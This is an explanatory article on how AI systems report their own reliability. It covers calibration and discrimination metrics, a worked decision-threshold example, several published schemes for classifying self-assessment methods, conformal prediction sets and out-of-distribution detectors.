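# How AI self-assessment methods are classified and chosen

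## What is AI self-assessment?

AI self-assessment is information an AI system provides about how much people or other programs can trust its output or its ability to do a task. For example, a classifier that reads medical images may attach a probability to each diagnosis, and a robot may predict, before it sets off, whether it will reach its goal. The system then produces both an answer or action and a report on how reliable it is.

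*A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024), a guide for engineers choosing a method, distinguishes a system's prediction, which is its answer for one input, from its self-assessment, which measures its confidence in that answer. Two identical predictions can have very different self-assessments. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a program that looks for retinal disease in eye scans. It may put the chance of disease at 0.1% for one patient and 30% for another. It would label neither scan as diseased, but a doctor would probably order further tests for only the second patient.

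### From an input to a cost

Canal and colleagues describe the path from data to consequences as a chain of functions. For the eye scan, the chain is as follows.

1. A model *f* takes an input *x*, the scan, and computes an internal result *z* = *f*(*x*). Here *z* might be a pair of probabilities, 0.7 for diseased and 0.3 for healthy.
2. A function *h* turns that result into a prediction *ŷ* = *h*(*z*). Usually it picks the most probable label, in this case "diseased".
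3. A function *g* produces the self-assessment *s* = *g*(*x*, *z*, *ŷ*). The simplest version of *g* copies out the highest probability, so *s* = 0.7.
4. A decision-maker *δ*, who may be a person or a program, reads *x*, *ŷ* and *s* and picks an action *a*, such as referring the patient to a specialist.
5. A cost *ℓ*(*x*, *y*, *a*) follows, where *y* is the true state of the eye.

Because *h* and *g* are separate functions, an engineer can often change the self-assessment without changing any predictions. The harm depends on the truth and the doctor's action, not directly on the prediction *ŷ* or the self-assessment *s*. A wrong prediction does no harm if the doctor overrules it, and a self-assessment is useful only if it changes what the doctor does.

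The aim is to minimize the expected loss, *C* = E[*ℓ*(*x*, *y*, *a*)], averaged over the cases the system will handle and over the decision-maker's choices, since people do not always act the same way on the same information. In the simplest case, the action is to accept a label, and the loss is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right, so *C* is the error rate.

To compute *C*, an engineer has to know the costs and how the decision-maker behaves, but often knows neither. Some methods tune *g* directly to the decision, but most researchers judge self-assessment by general measures that don't depend on the decision. The two most important are calibration and discrimination.

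### Calibration

A confidence score is a single number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely an output is to be correct. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of cases that turn out correct. For example, if a calibrated program gives a group of eye scans an 80% chance of disease, eight in ten of them show disease. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy and underconfident when it is lower. The same model can be overconfident in one part of the range of scores and underconfident in another. In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) considers overconfidence worse because it gives a false sense of security. Valdenegro-Toro attributes miscalibration to training, since developers usually train models to give correct answers and seldom to report calibrated probabilities.

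Calibration is a property of groups of predictions and doesn't guarantee that any one of them is correct. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested models that choose among options written in ordinary language. One of them, a commercial model named Jev, assigned a probability of 1.00 (rounded to two decimals) to 728 of its answers to Portuguese requests, and 724 of those were correct. Jev was very well calibrated on these answers, but the four wrong ones had the same rounded probability as the correct ones.

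The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin *b*, and n is the total. For example, suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6.

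| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.06. The model is overconfident in the upper group and perfectly calibrated in the lower one. When the worst case matters, Valdenegro-Toro suggests using the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group and is 0.10 here.

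One known weakness of ECE is that opposite errors can cancel inside a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. Suppose a model makes 50 predictions at 0.8 confidence, of which 70% are right, and 50 at 0.7, of which 80% are right. If the two groups fall in separate bins, the ECE is 0.10, but if they share a bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75 and the ECE is zero.

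ECE without bins has a different problem, which is that a tiny change in a predictor's outputs can change it sharply. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives an example with two equally common inputs, the first always negative and the second always positive. A predictor that gives both a 0.5 chance of being positive is perfectly calibrated. If its outputs change to 0.499 and 0.501 respectively, the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499, because each input now forms its own group with an outcome rate of 0% or 100%. So a small difference in ECE between two methods may reflect how ECE was measured.

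### Discrimination

The model in the table got 72 of its 100 answers right. Suppose we replace all its confidences with 0.72. All the answers now fall into one bin whose confidence equals its accuracy, so the ECE falls from 0.06 to zero. The self-assessment has improved by this measure, but it has lost all its information about which answers are wrong. With the original confidences, a user with time to check 40 answers could have checked the 40 at confidence 0.6 and found 16 errors. Now the user has to pick 40 at random and will find about 11.

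The constant 0.72 lacks discrimination, which is how well an estimate ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and chance scores 0.5. The example has 72 × 28 = 2,016 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 768 pairs and ties in 960, so the AUROC is (768 + 480) / 2,016, or about 0.62. The constant scores 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

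A model can also rank its answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses a pair of answers, one right and one wrong, to show that neither property implies the other. If the right answer has a confidence of, say, 0.99 and the wrong one 0.95, the ranking is perfect, but the model is badly overconfident because its average confidence is 0.97 and only half its answers are right.

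Measurements on language models also show the difference. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of getting a confidence score from a model and found ECEs of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. Yet one signal had more than twice the resolution of another, so it separated groups of answers with high and low accuracy far better. The pooled ECEs come from somewhat different questions for each signal, so the tie is only approximate. Accuracy is also distinct from calibration. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 leading language models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

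When a system avoids errors by withholding its least confident answers, weak discrimination makes it withhold many correct answers too. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce errors to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. That share is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it drops below 5% only from about 0.95. According to Yona and colleagues, published scores for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. Scores can be higher on other tasks, and Brom and Weigang measured 0.80 to 0.96 on multiple-choice questions with five options.

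### Calibration sets and distribution shift

Engineers can often correct poor calibration by adjusting the self-assessment on a calibration set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training. If the model had trained on these examples, its accuracy on them would make its confidence look more justified than it is. Brom and Weigang used 1,000 requests for the adjustment and another 1,000 to measure the result. For one open model working in Portuguese, fitting a single number on the first 1,000 reduced the ECE on the second from 0.110 to 0.045.

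Recalibration holds for data like the calibration set. Distribution shift is a change in the kind of data a system receives, and Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco that then has to drive through a Boston winter. They stress that calibration is not guaranteed to hold on data that differ meaningfully from the training data. Developers also cannot foresee every shift. In Brom and Weigang's tests, a confidence threshold chosen on English requests was supposed to keep accuracy at 95% among the answers above it. It did so in 8 of 51 other locales, which are versions of the same requests for other languages and regions.

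### The box game

Canal and colleagues use a small game to connect confidence with decisions. A player receives $20 and a closed box containing either $100 or nothing. She can keep the $20 or give it back to open the box. An AI system predicts what is inside and outputs its confidence *c* that the box holds the $100. How high must *c* be before she should open it?

They put the break-even confidence at 25%. They reason that a win brings a profit of $80, so the player should open the box when $80 × *c* exceeds the $20 she could keep. This mixes two baselines. The $80 subtracts the $20 she hands back, so it measures her gain from after she received the $20. The $20 for keeping and the $0 for an empty box are measured from before she received it. If every outcome is measured from before the gift, opening yields $100 × *c* on average and keeping yields $20, so the break-even confidence is 20%.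 Measuring from after the gift gives the same answer, because opening wins $80 with probability *c* and loses $20 otherwise, an average of 100*c* − 20 dollars, against zero for keeping.

This mistake is common. Elkan (2001) showed in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that costs can be measured from any baseline as long as it stays fixed, and found a similar mistake in the cost table of a widely used German credit dataset. The table assigns a cost to refusing a good customer but none to refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same money after either refusal. In the box game, the mistake matters only for confidences between 20% and 25%. A player who follows the 25% rule at *c* = 0.22 gives up an average of $2.

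The point of the game still holds with the corrected threshold. The player has only two options, so an error in *c* costs her money only when it puts *c* on the wrong side of 20%.

| True chance of $100 | Reported confidence | Action | Average result | Loss against best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | open | $60 | $0 |
| 23% | 18% | keep | $20 | $3 |
| 15% | 22% | open | $15 | $5 |
| 90% | 10% | keep | $20 | $70 |

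The 30-point error in the first row costs nothing, while the 5-point error in the second costs $3. Calibration therefore matters most near the threshold, where even a small error can change the action. The last row shows that a large error can still push a score across the threshold from far away, and then it costs much more. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) states the general condition for medical decisions. A model can support the best choice at a threshold even if its scores are miscalibrated elsewhere, provided that cases scored above the threshold are positive at a rate higher than the threshold and cases scored below it are positive at a lower rate.

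Better discrimination also earns the player more money. Suppose 30% of all boxes are full. A system that always outputs 0.30 is calibrated, and a player who trusts it opens every box and averages $30. Another calibrated system outputs 0.80 for a third of the boxes and 0.05 for the rest. A player who trusts this one opens only the boxes rated 0.80, keeps her $20 when she gets any other box, and averages $40.

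Brom and Weigang measured the same effect with real predictions. They let a program act alone when confidence reached a threshold and sent every other case to a person. They assigned a loss of 1 to each human review and 10 to each wrong action, which makes 0.9 the best threshold for a calibrated model. At that threshold, one open model's original confidences gave an average loss of 0.99 per case, hardly better than the loss of 1 from sending every case to a person. After the confidences were adjusted on the calibration set, the average loss fell to 0.79.

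The game uses a single threshold for simplicity. If the prize were $40, the player should open only above 50%, and a system whose confidence was accurate only around 20% could mislead her. When the stakes vary or are unknown in advance, confidence has to be accurate over a wider range. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proposes a measure for this situation, called the cutoff calibration error. It checks calibration over every interval of confidence, so that each decision-maker can apply a threshold that suits their own stakes.

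## How have researchers classified self-assessment methods?

The player in the box game needs a single number from her AI system, but a doctor may prefer a short list of possible diagnoses, and someone supervising a robot may want a forecast of its success. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and human-computer interaction all work on such reports and have classified the methods for producing them in different ways.

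A classification scheme sorts methods along one or more axes. Each axis is a question about a method, such as what it estimates or when, and the possible answers are the categories. The schemes differ largely because researchers designed them for different purposes.

### A scheme for choosing a method

In their guide for engineers, Canal and colleagues use six axes:

- **AI task:** what the system does, such as classifying images or tracking an object.
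- **Uncertainty representation:** the form of the report, such as a single confidence score or a set of possible answers.
- **Generic metrics:** measures of quality that ignore the decision, such as ECE.
- **Estimation mechanism:** whether engineers build the estimate into the model or add it after training.
- **Design parameters:** the settings that an engineer can tune.
- **Downstream decision:** who or what reads the report, and what depends on it.

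Temperature scaling, a simple example, divides a classifier's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A higher temperature lowers the confidence. Canal and colleagues list its task as classification among several labels and its representation as a single confidence score. Its metrics include ECE and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Engineers add it after training, using a calibration set to tune only the temperature.

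Unlike the others, the downstream decision isn't an attribute of a technique, as Canal and colleagues acknowledge. They include it because the usable forms of a report depend on its reader. A person may not be able to interpret a complicated set of probabilities, whereas a tracking program may need a detailed description of the uncertainty in every measured position.

### Schemes for robots and other autonomous systems

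A robot has to judge its ability to complete a whole task as well as the accuracy of single predictions. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, sorted methods for this purpose into three types by the kind of algorithm they use. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe each type with examples.

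**Test-based** methods use ideas from statistical testing, such as measures of the distance between two probability distributions. For example, Guyer and Dietterich's method estimates the probability that an agent's total reward over a fixed period will fall within a range the user chooses.

**Learning-based** methods train a model of the system's competence. For example, Basich and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Their agents learn from experience and human feedback to recognize abnormal conditions, then choose how much to do without human help.

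**Knowledge-based** methods reason from information that experts have encoded in databases or ontologies (formal descriptions of the things in a domain and how they relate). Infantino and colleagues built an ontology that lets a humanoid robot answer questions about its own internal processes and functions.

Israelsen and colleagues find different weaknesses in each group. The test-based methods they review tend to cover only one aspect of performance, or track signals not directly related to the quality of decisions. The learning-based methods concentrate on a single task, and the knowledge-based ones need special data structures that rarely scale to tasks with many kinds of uncertainty. The researchers have a competing method, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, and base these judgments on a few examples of each type. Their method is mainly test-based, but it also trains a model to predict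 how well the agent's planning algorithm will perform and relies on experts to set the standard for success, so it doesn't fit neatly into one group.

An earlier survey, *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018), has a wider scope. It covers "algorithmic assurances", which are programmed features meant to calibrate a user's trust in an AI system. These include confidence reports, explanations, and models that people can easily interpret. Unlike in the previous section, "calibrate" here means adjusting a person's trust to suit the system, so that the person neither relies on it too much nor ignores it when it could help.

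Israelsen and Ahmed exclude what they call hard assurances, such as evidence that a system meets its design specification, because engineers use these mainly for certification and seldom to adjust a user's trust during operation. They also recommend judging an assurance by what people do rather than by how much trust they report. In an experiment they cite by Dzindolet and colleagues, feedback about a system's performance raised people's reported trust but did not change their behavior to match.

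The survey arranges assurances in seven classes along a spectrum from integral assurances, which affect the system's core functions, to supplemental ones, which have no direct effect on its performance. Temperature scaling would be supplemental by this definition, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number never changes which score is highest and therefore never changes the predicted label. Israelsen and Ahmed also suggest sorting assurances by the capability they come from and the part of trust they target, as in a "planning-competence" assurance, or by whether they adapt to each user's experience.

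Norton, Admoni and colleagues classify metrics rather than methods in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*. They aim to give researchers a common language for evaluating robots that assess themselves. They define proficiency by how likely a robot is to accomplish a task, how fully, within what time, in which variations of the environment, and against what standard. A robot can assess its proficiency before, during or after the task.

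They also divide the interaction between robot and human into four stages. In their running example, a robot collects bolts and screws in a bin for a person who is building gearboxes.

1. The robot assesses whether it can fill the bin correctly and on time.
2. It communicates that assessment to the person.
3. The person interprets the message and responds, perhaps with a question about one of the parts.
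4. The robot observes the response and may then explain itself differently or reassess the task.

Only 13 of the 59 entries in their summary of metrics belong to the first stage. These include how well uncertainty matches performance, and the difference between predicted and actual completion time. The other 46 concern communication, the person's understanding and the robot's perception of the person. An accurate self-assessment can therefore score well in the first stage and still be a poor message, for example if the person takes too long to understand it.

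### A scheme for language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out a task in several steps, for example by making a plan, searching for documents and running other programs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) organizes research on when to trust such agents, since most earlier methods handle a single question and answer. It uses three axes: what the uncertainty is (five categories), how a method estimates or uses it (nine), and where in the agent's work it arises (six).

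Suppose an agent retrieves documents, writes its answer ten times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of uncertainty. This method belongs to sampling and consistency on the "how" axis and to retrieval on the "where" axis. Lin and colleagues found this pairing of method and stage in 18 of the 120 papers they collected, more than any other pairing. The method is harder to place on the "what" axis, because the disagreement could come from gaps in the model's knowledge, an ambiguous question or documents that contradict each other.

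### Comparing the schemes

The table compares the schemes on four questions. "No axis" means the authors don't sort by that question, even if they discuss it elsewhere.

| Scheme | What it sorts | What does it estimate? | How does it work? | When, relative to the task? | Who uses it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal and colleagues | Methods, mostly for classification | Form of the report | Built into the model or added after training | No axis | Decision that the report serves |
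| Conlon and colleagues | Methods for autonomous systems | No axis | Tests, learning or encoded knowledge | No axis | No axis |
| Israelsen and Ahmed | Features that affect trust | Capability concerned, such as planning | Degree of effect on core functions | No axis | Part of the user's trust that it targets |
| Norton and colleagues | Metrics for robots and their human partners | Uncertainty, performance, time or events | No axis | Before, during or after | Three of the four interaction stages |
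| Lin and colleagues | Papers on language-model agents | Source of the uncertainty | Family of methods | No axis, but stage of the agent's work | No axis |

Only Norton and colleagues sort self-assessments by when they happen relative to the task. The stages that Lin and colleagues use are a poor substitute for timing, because an agent may plan, search and use tools many times during one task. Canal and colleagues' time-related axis concerns the training of the model. Machine learning and robotics also use the term "post-hoc" differently. In machine learning, a "post-hoc" method is one that engineers add to a trained model, while in robotics a "post hoc" assessment is one that a robot makes after finishing a task. A robot that uses a temperature-scaled score to forecast its success before setting off is therefore using what machine-learning engineers call a post-hoc method to make what roboticists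 call an *a priori* assessment.

Neither the three types of Conlon and colleagues nor the axes of Lin and colleagues include the user. Lin and colleagues considered a separate axis for responses to uncertainty, such as abstaining or handing a task to someone else, but decided against it because it would have had only two categories and left most papers without a label. Instead, they list abstention as a family of methods, alongside the techniques that produce the estimates.

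### How researchers build and check a scheme

Canal and colleagues chose axes they considered important for designing and evaluating self-assessments. Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2025) used a more formal procedure in *A Taxonomy for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI* to classify explanations of AI outputs that also tell the user about uncertainty. They followed an 18-step process by Kundisch and colleagues, which extends a method that Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann published in 2013. The main steps of the process are as follows.

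1. The designers state the purpose of the scheme and choose its overall subject.
2. They set ending conditions. These include having no duplicate axes or categories, and adding no new axis in the final round.
3. They draft the axes and revise them over several rounds. In some rounds they start from concepts they already know, and in others from examples.
4. Once the scheme meets the ending conditions, they evaluate it.

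Förster and colleagues discussed the scheme among themselves for several weeks, then searched the literature, found 143 relevant papers and revised their draft. Their scheme has four main branches: uncertainty in the data, uncertainty in the model, the explanation, and the human user. They had completed three of five planned rounds, with a structured literature search and consultations with 12 outside experts still to come, and they state that the scheme may be incomplete. Even after the last round, meeting the ending conditions would show only that this team had stopped finding new axes, and a different team might settle on different ones.

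To collect papers for their scheme, Lin and colleagues searched five databases for work that combined terms for uncertainty, language models and agents. The searches returned 2,405 records, of which 1,736 were distinct. They eventually assembled a bibliography of 574 works, then added 143 papers on unrelated subjects as a check. Two annotators independently marked each of the 717 papers as core, background or excluded.

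The annotators agreed on 537 papers, or 74.9%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both annotators used "background" much more than the other labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.749 − 0.423) / (1 − 0.423) ≈ 0.565

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Lin and colleagues call their result moderate. For each of the 180 disagreements, a language model proposed one of the two labels and a third person made the final decision, accepting the model's proposal 144 times. The process left 120 core papers to classify under the scheme.

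The unrelated papers should have been easy to reject because Lin and colleagues had removed any that mentioned language models, agents or uncertainty. In 39 of the 143 cases, however, one annotator marked the paper as relevant. The third person corrected all 39, but so many mistakes on obvious cases suggest that some of the other disagreements also came from careless labelling rather than unclear criteria.

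The 74.9% figure measures agreement on which papers to include. Two annotators also labelled the 120 core papers on the three axes and settled their differences by discussion, but Lin and colleagues give no agreement rate for the labels. That rate would be more useful for judging the scheme itself, because it would show how often two readers put the same paper in the same category.

Lin and colleagues checked for missing papers using the reference lists of two closely related surveys. They had covered 79 of the 83 papers on those lists that met their criteria. The check can't reveal papers that the other surveys also missed.

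### Overlaps and gaps

The schemes above are not ideal, because some methods do not fit exactly one category on each axis, and a method's category on one axis can indicate its category on another.

The 120 papers collected by Lin and colleagues have 206 labels for the stage of the agent's work and 210 for the family of methods. A paper can have several labels of each kind, so the counts are easy to misread. Lin and colleagues conclude that methods specifically for memory, the information an agent stores for later use, are scarce. Although 31 papers have the memory label, only four have it as their sole stage, and 20 are also labeled for retrieval.

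Canal and colleagues run into a similar problem with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training and measures how much repeated predictions vary. The dropout probability affects both the model's training and its self-assessment, so it does not belong to only one of them.

Other items have no category. Lin and colleagues give 32 of the 120 papers no label for the source of uncertainty, mostly because these papers are benchmarks or analyses that don't assume a particular source. Their scheme also has no numbered family for temperature scaling, which is a standard entry for Canal and colleagues. Lin and colleagues treat calibration as a property that any estimate can have, and 59 of their core papers report it.

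The axes also depend on each other. In Canal and colleagues' scheme, the form of a report largely determines which metrics apply. ECE and the Brier score apply to a single confidence score, while a set of possible answers is judged by its size and how often it contains the correct answer. In Lin and colleagues' scheme, all 12 papers on uncertainty that passes between agents are also labeled as multi-agent systems, because the first category by definition involves more than one agent. Canal and colleagues conclude that, because their own axes overlap, a single decision tree is unlikely to lead every user to the best method.

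Overlapping categories can still be useful. Lin and colleagues put uncertainty from tools on the same axis as two older categories, randomness and lack of knowledge. It overlaps with both, because a tool may be inherently noisy or the agent may not know how reliable it is. They keep the extra category because it calls for a different remedy. An agent with an unreliable tool can query it again, while an agent that has built on an early mistake may have to undo several steps.

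Researchers also use classification schemes to look for neglected subjects, by checking which combinations of categories have few papers. Lin and colleagues took their search terms from their own axes, so some of the gaps they found may exist only because their searches missed papers that use other words. They therefore checked three apparent gaps with new searches that avoided their category names. One gap was whether a small model's uncertainty estimates remain reliable after distillation, in which it learns to imitate a larger model. In one of the seven papers they read in full, researchers had trained a small model to reproduce probability estimates about an opponent and had scored those estimates turn by turn. Lin and colleagues then narrowed their claim, saying only that they had found no test of whether the small model's forecasts of final success stay calibrated when it acts on its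 own.

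## What can a self-assessment estimate?

Canal and colleagues list four common forms of report: a confidence score, a distribution over the possible outputs, an interval or set of answers, and an out-of-distribution score, which measures how likely an input is to come from a different source than the training data. A less common form, the competence score, estimates the probability that an error stays below a limit the user sets. The table gives an example of each for a program that reads eye scans.

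| Form | Example report for one scan | Standard metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | The diagnosis "diabetic retinopathy" has a 0.60 chance of being right | ECE, Brier score |
| Output distribution | Retinopathy 0.60, macular degeneration 0.25, glaucoma 0.10, healthy 0.05 | Negative log-likelihood |
| Prediction set | Retinopathy or macular degeneration | Coverage and average size |
| Out-of-distribution score | 90% of the training scans are more unusual than this one | AUROC for familiar against unfamiliar inputs |
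| Competence score | The error has a 0.72 chance of staying below the limit | Average precision |

### Confidence scores and output distributions

A classifier usually computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function turns the logits *z*₁, …, *z*_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(*z*)_k = exp(*z*_k) / Σ_j exp(*z*_j)

The largest of these numbers is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, which is the simplest confidence score.

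A single confidence score leaves out the alternatives. Suppose a program gives a diagnosis a confidence of 0.60. If the remaining 0.40 belongs to one other disease, a single further test may be enough to tell the two apart, but if it is spread over ten diseases, the doctor has much more work to do. Confidence also counts every error as equally bad, whether the program confuses two mild conditions or misses a serious one.

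An output distribution fills the first gap by giving a probability for every label. When the output is a quantity, such as a delivery time, the model can report the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of a normal distribution. The standard metric is the negative log-likelihood, −ln *p*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is the probability (or, for quantities, the probability density) that the model gave to the true outcome *y*. Lower is better. For a normal distribution it equals

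½ ln(2π*σ*²) + (*y* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²)

Suppose two models both forecast a delivery time of 40 minutes, one with a standard deviation of 5 minutes and the other with 10. A lower score is better. If the delivery takes 42 minutes, the model with the narrower forecast scores better, with 2.61 against 3.24. If it takes 50 minutes, that model scores worse, with 4.53 against 3.72.

The weakness of this approach is that engineers have to assume a shape for the distribution. If most deliveries arrive a few minutes early or late but a few arrive hours late, a symmetrical normal distribution can't represent that pattern. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that when the assumed shape is wrong, the reported standard deviation may be unreliable even with infinite data.

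### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a set of candidate answers built to contain the true answer with a chosen probability. For quantities, it is usually an interval. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. Engineers have to check the average size of the sets as well as their coverage, because a set that lists every possible answer has perfect coverage but is useless.

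Conformal prediction builds such sets from any trained model. Suppose an engineer has a calibration set of 99 eye scans and will accept an error rate *α* of 10%. The first version that Angelopoulos and Bates describe works as follows.

1. For each of the 99 scans, the engineer computes a score, which is 1 minus the softmax probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
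2. She sorts the scores from smallest to largest.
3. She finds the rank of the cut-off by rounding (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) up to a whole number, where *n* is the number of scores. Here 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new scan, the program computes the score that each diagnosis would have if it were the true one. It keeps every diagnosis that scores 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

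For the scan in the table, retinopathy (0.60) and macular degeneration (0.25) stay in the set, and glaucoma (0.10) and "healthy" (0.05) drop out.

This works because the score of the new scan's true diagnosis, when ranked with the 99 calibration scores, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. This assumes that the new scan comes from the same source as the others and that there are no ties. The set contains the true diagnosis exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage* (2025) gives the general result that, if the scores are distinct, coverage equals the rank of the cut-off divided by *n* + 1.

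The argument requires the 100 cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. It does not require the model to be accurate. A poor model still gets 90% coverage, but its sets are larger. If the scores were random numbers, for example, each label would have a 90% chance of being in the set, so the average set would contain 90% of the labels. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore treat the choice of score as an important engineering decision.

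Very small calibration sets also give useless results. With nine scores and a 10% error rate, the cut-off is the largest score. With eight, it would be the ninth smallest, which doesn't exist. The usual convention then makes the cut-off infinite, so the prediction set contains every label. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) notes that this preserves the guarantee formally but provides no information.

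### Why the guarantee is an average

The 90% is an average over all cases. Suppose 80% of patients have clear scans and 20% have cloudy ones. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of the clear scans and 70% of the cloudy ones, overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The guarantee holds, but the set for a cloudy scan has a 30% chance of missing the true diagnosis. For the same reason, a set with only one diagnosis does not mean that the diagnosis is 90% certain.

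Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple score used above tends to produce this pattern. It gives the smallest sets on average, but covers hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often. They describe another score, meant to even out the coverage, that adds up the softmax probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one.

When the groups are known in advance, a more direct remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that this guarantees the coverage within each group. It requires more data, because at a 10% error rate the clear scans and the cloudy scans would each need at least nine calibration examples of their own to rule out any diagnosis at all.

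The remedy can't be extended to every individual input. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) observe that many users want a guarantee for a particular person, but that an exact one is impossible without assumptions about the data. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues proves this for inputs that vary continuously, so that the same input almost never occurs twice.

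1. Pick any scan *x* and any diagnosis *y*, however implausible.
2. Imagine a second population that is identical to the real one, except that with some tiny probability it produces exactly the scan *x* with the diagnosis *y*. In this population, *x* practically always comes with *y*.
3. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every input in every population must therefore include *y* in its set for *x* at least 90% of the time in the second population.
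4. If the added probability is small enough, data from the two populations will almost always look the same. The method can't tell which population it is working with, so it must include *y* just as often in the real one.

Because *y* could be any diagnosis, every diagnosis must appear in the set for every scan at least 90% of the time. The method is then no more informative than one that ignores the scan and lists every diagnosis 90% of the time and none the other 10%.

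The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. An engineer usually has only one, and once she has chosen the cut-off, the long-run coverage is fixed but may be above or below 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent data, this coverage follows a beta distribution across calibration sets. With 99 continuous scores and a 10% error rate, its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so a long-run coverage of 87% would not be unusual. With 999 scores, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

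*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, stresses that the guarantee holds for any data distribution but, like recalibration, can fail if that distribution later changes.

### Out-of-distribution scores

A model's softmax probabilities always add up to 1 over its labels. If someone gives the eye-scan program a photograph of a cat, it will still divide the whole probability among its diagnoses and may give one of them a high probability. An out-of-distribution score is meant to detect such inputs.

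Canal and colleagues consider the target ill-defined unless engineers specify how the data might change. Researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the existing labels still apply, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. In a semantic shift, the inputs belong to new classes, such as a disease that was absent from the training data, so the model has no correct label to give.

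Some detectors use the model's outputs. The simplest flags any input whose MSP is low. Another uses the energy score, ln Σ_k exp(*z*_k), which is computed from all the logits and tends to be larger for familiar inputs. Other detectors use features, the internal numbers that a neural network computes just before its logits. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, measures how far an input's features are from the average for each class, relative to how much those features normally vary. The standard metric for comparing detectors is AUROC, which here is the probability that a random familiar input gets a more familiar score than a random unfamiliar one.

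Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) examined whether newer detectors improve on MSP in *ImageNet-OOD*. They suspected that earlier tests had mixed the two kinds of shift, so that a detector could do well by noticing a different style of photograph. They used models trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and built a test from 31,807 images in 637 other classes of the larger collection that ImageNet-1K was drawn from. They removed ambiguous classes by hand, such as violas, which are nearly impossible to tell from violins in a photograph. The table gives the AUROC, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 13 networks, for MSP and five of the eight other detectors.

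| Detector | New classes, older test | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Errors, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | **86.9** |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | **80.7** | 84.8 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| ASH-B | **90.1** | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 65.9 |

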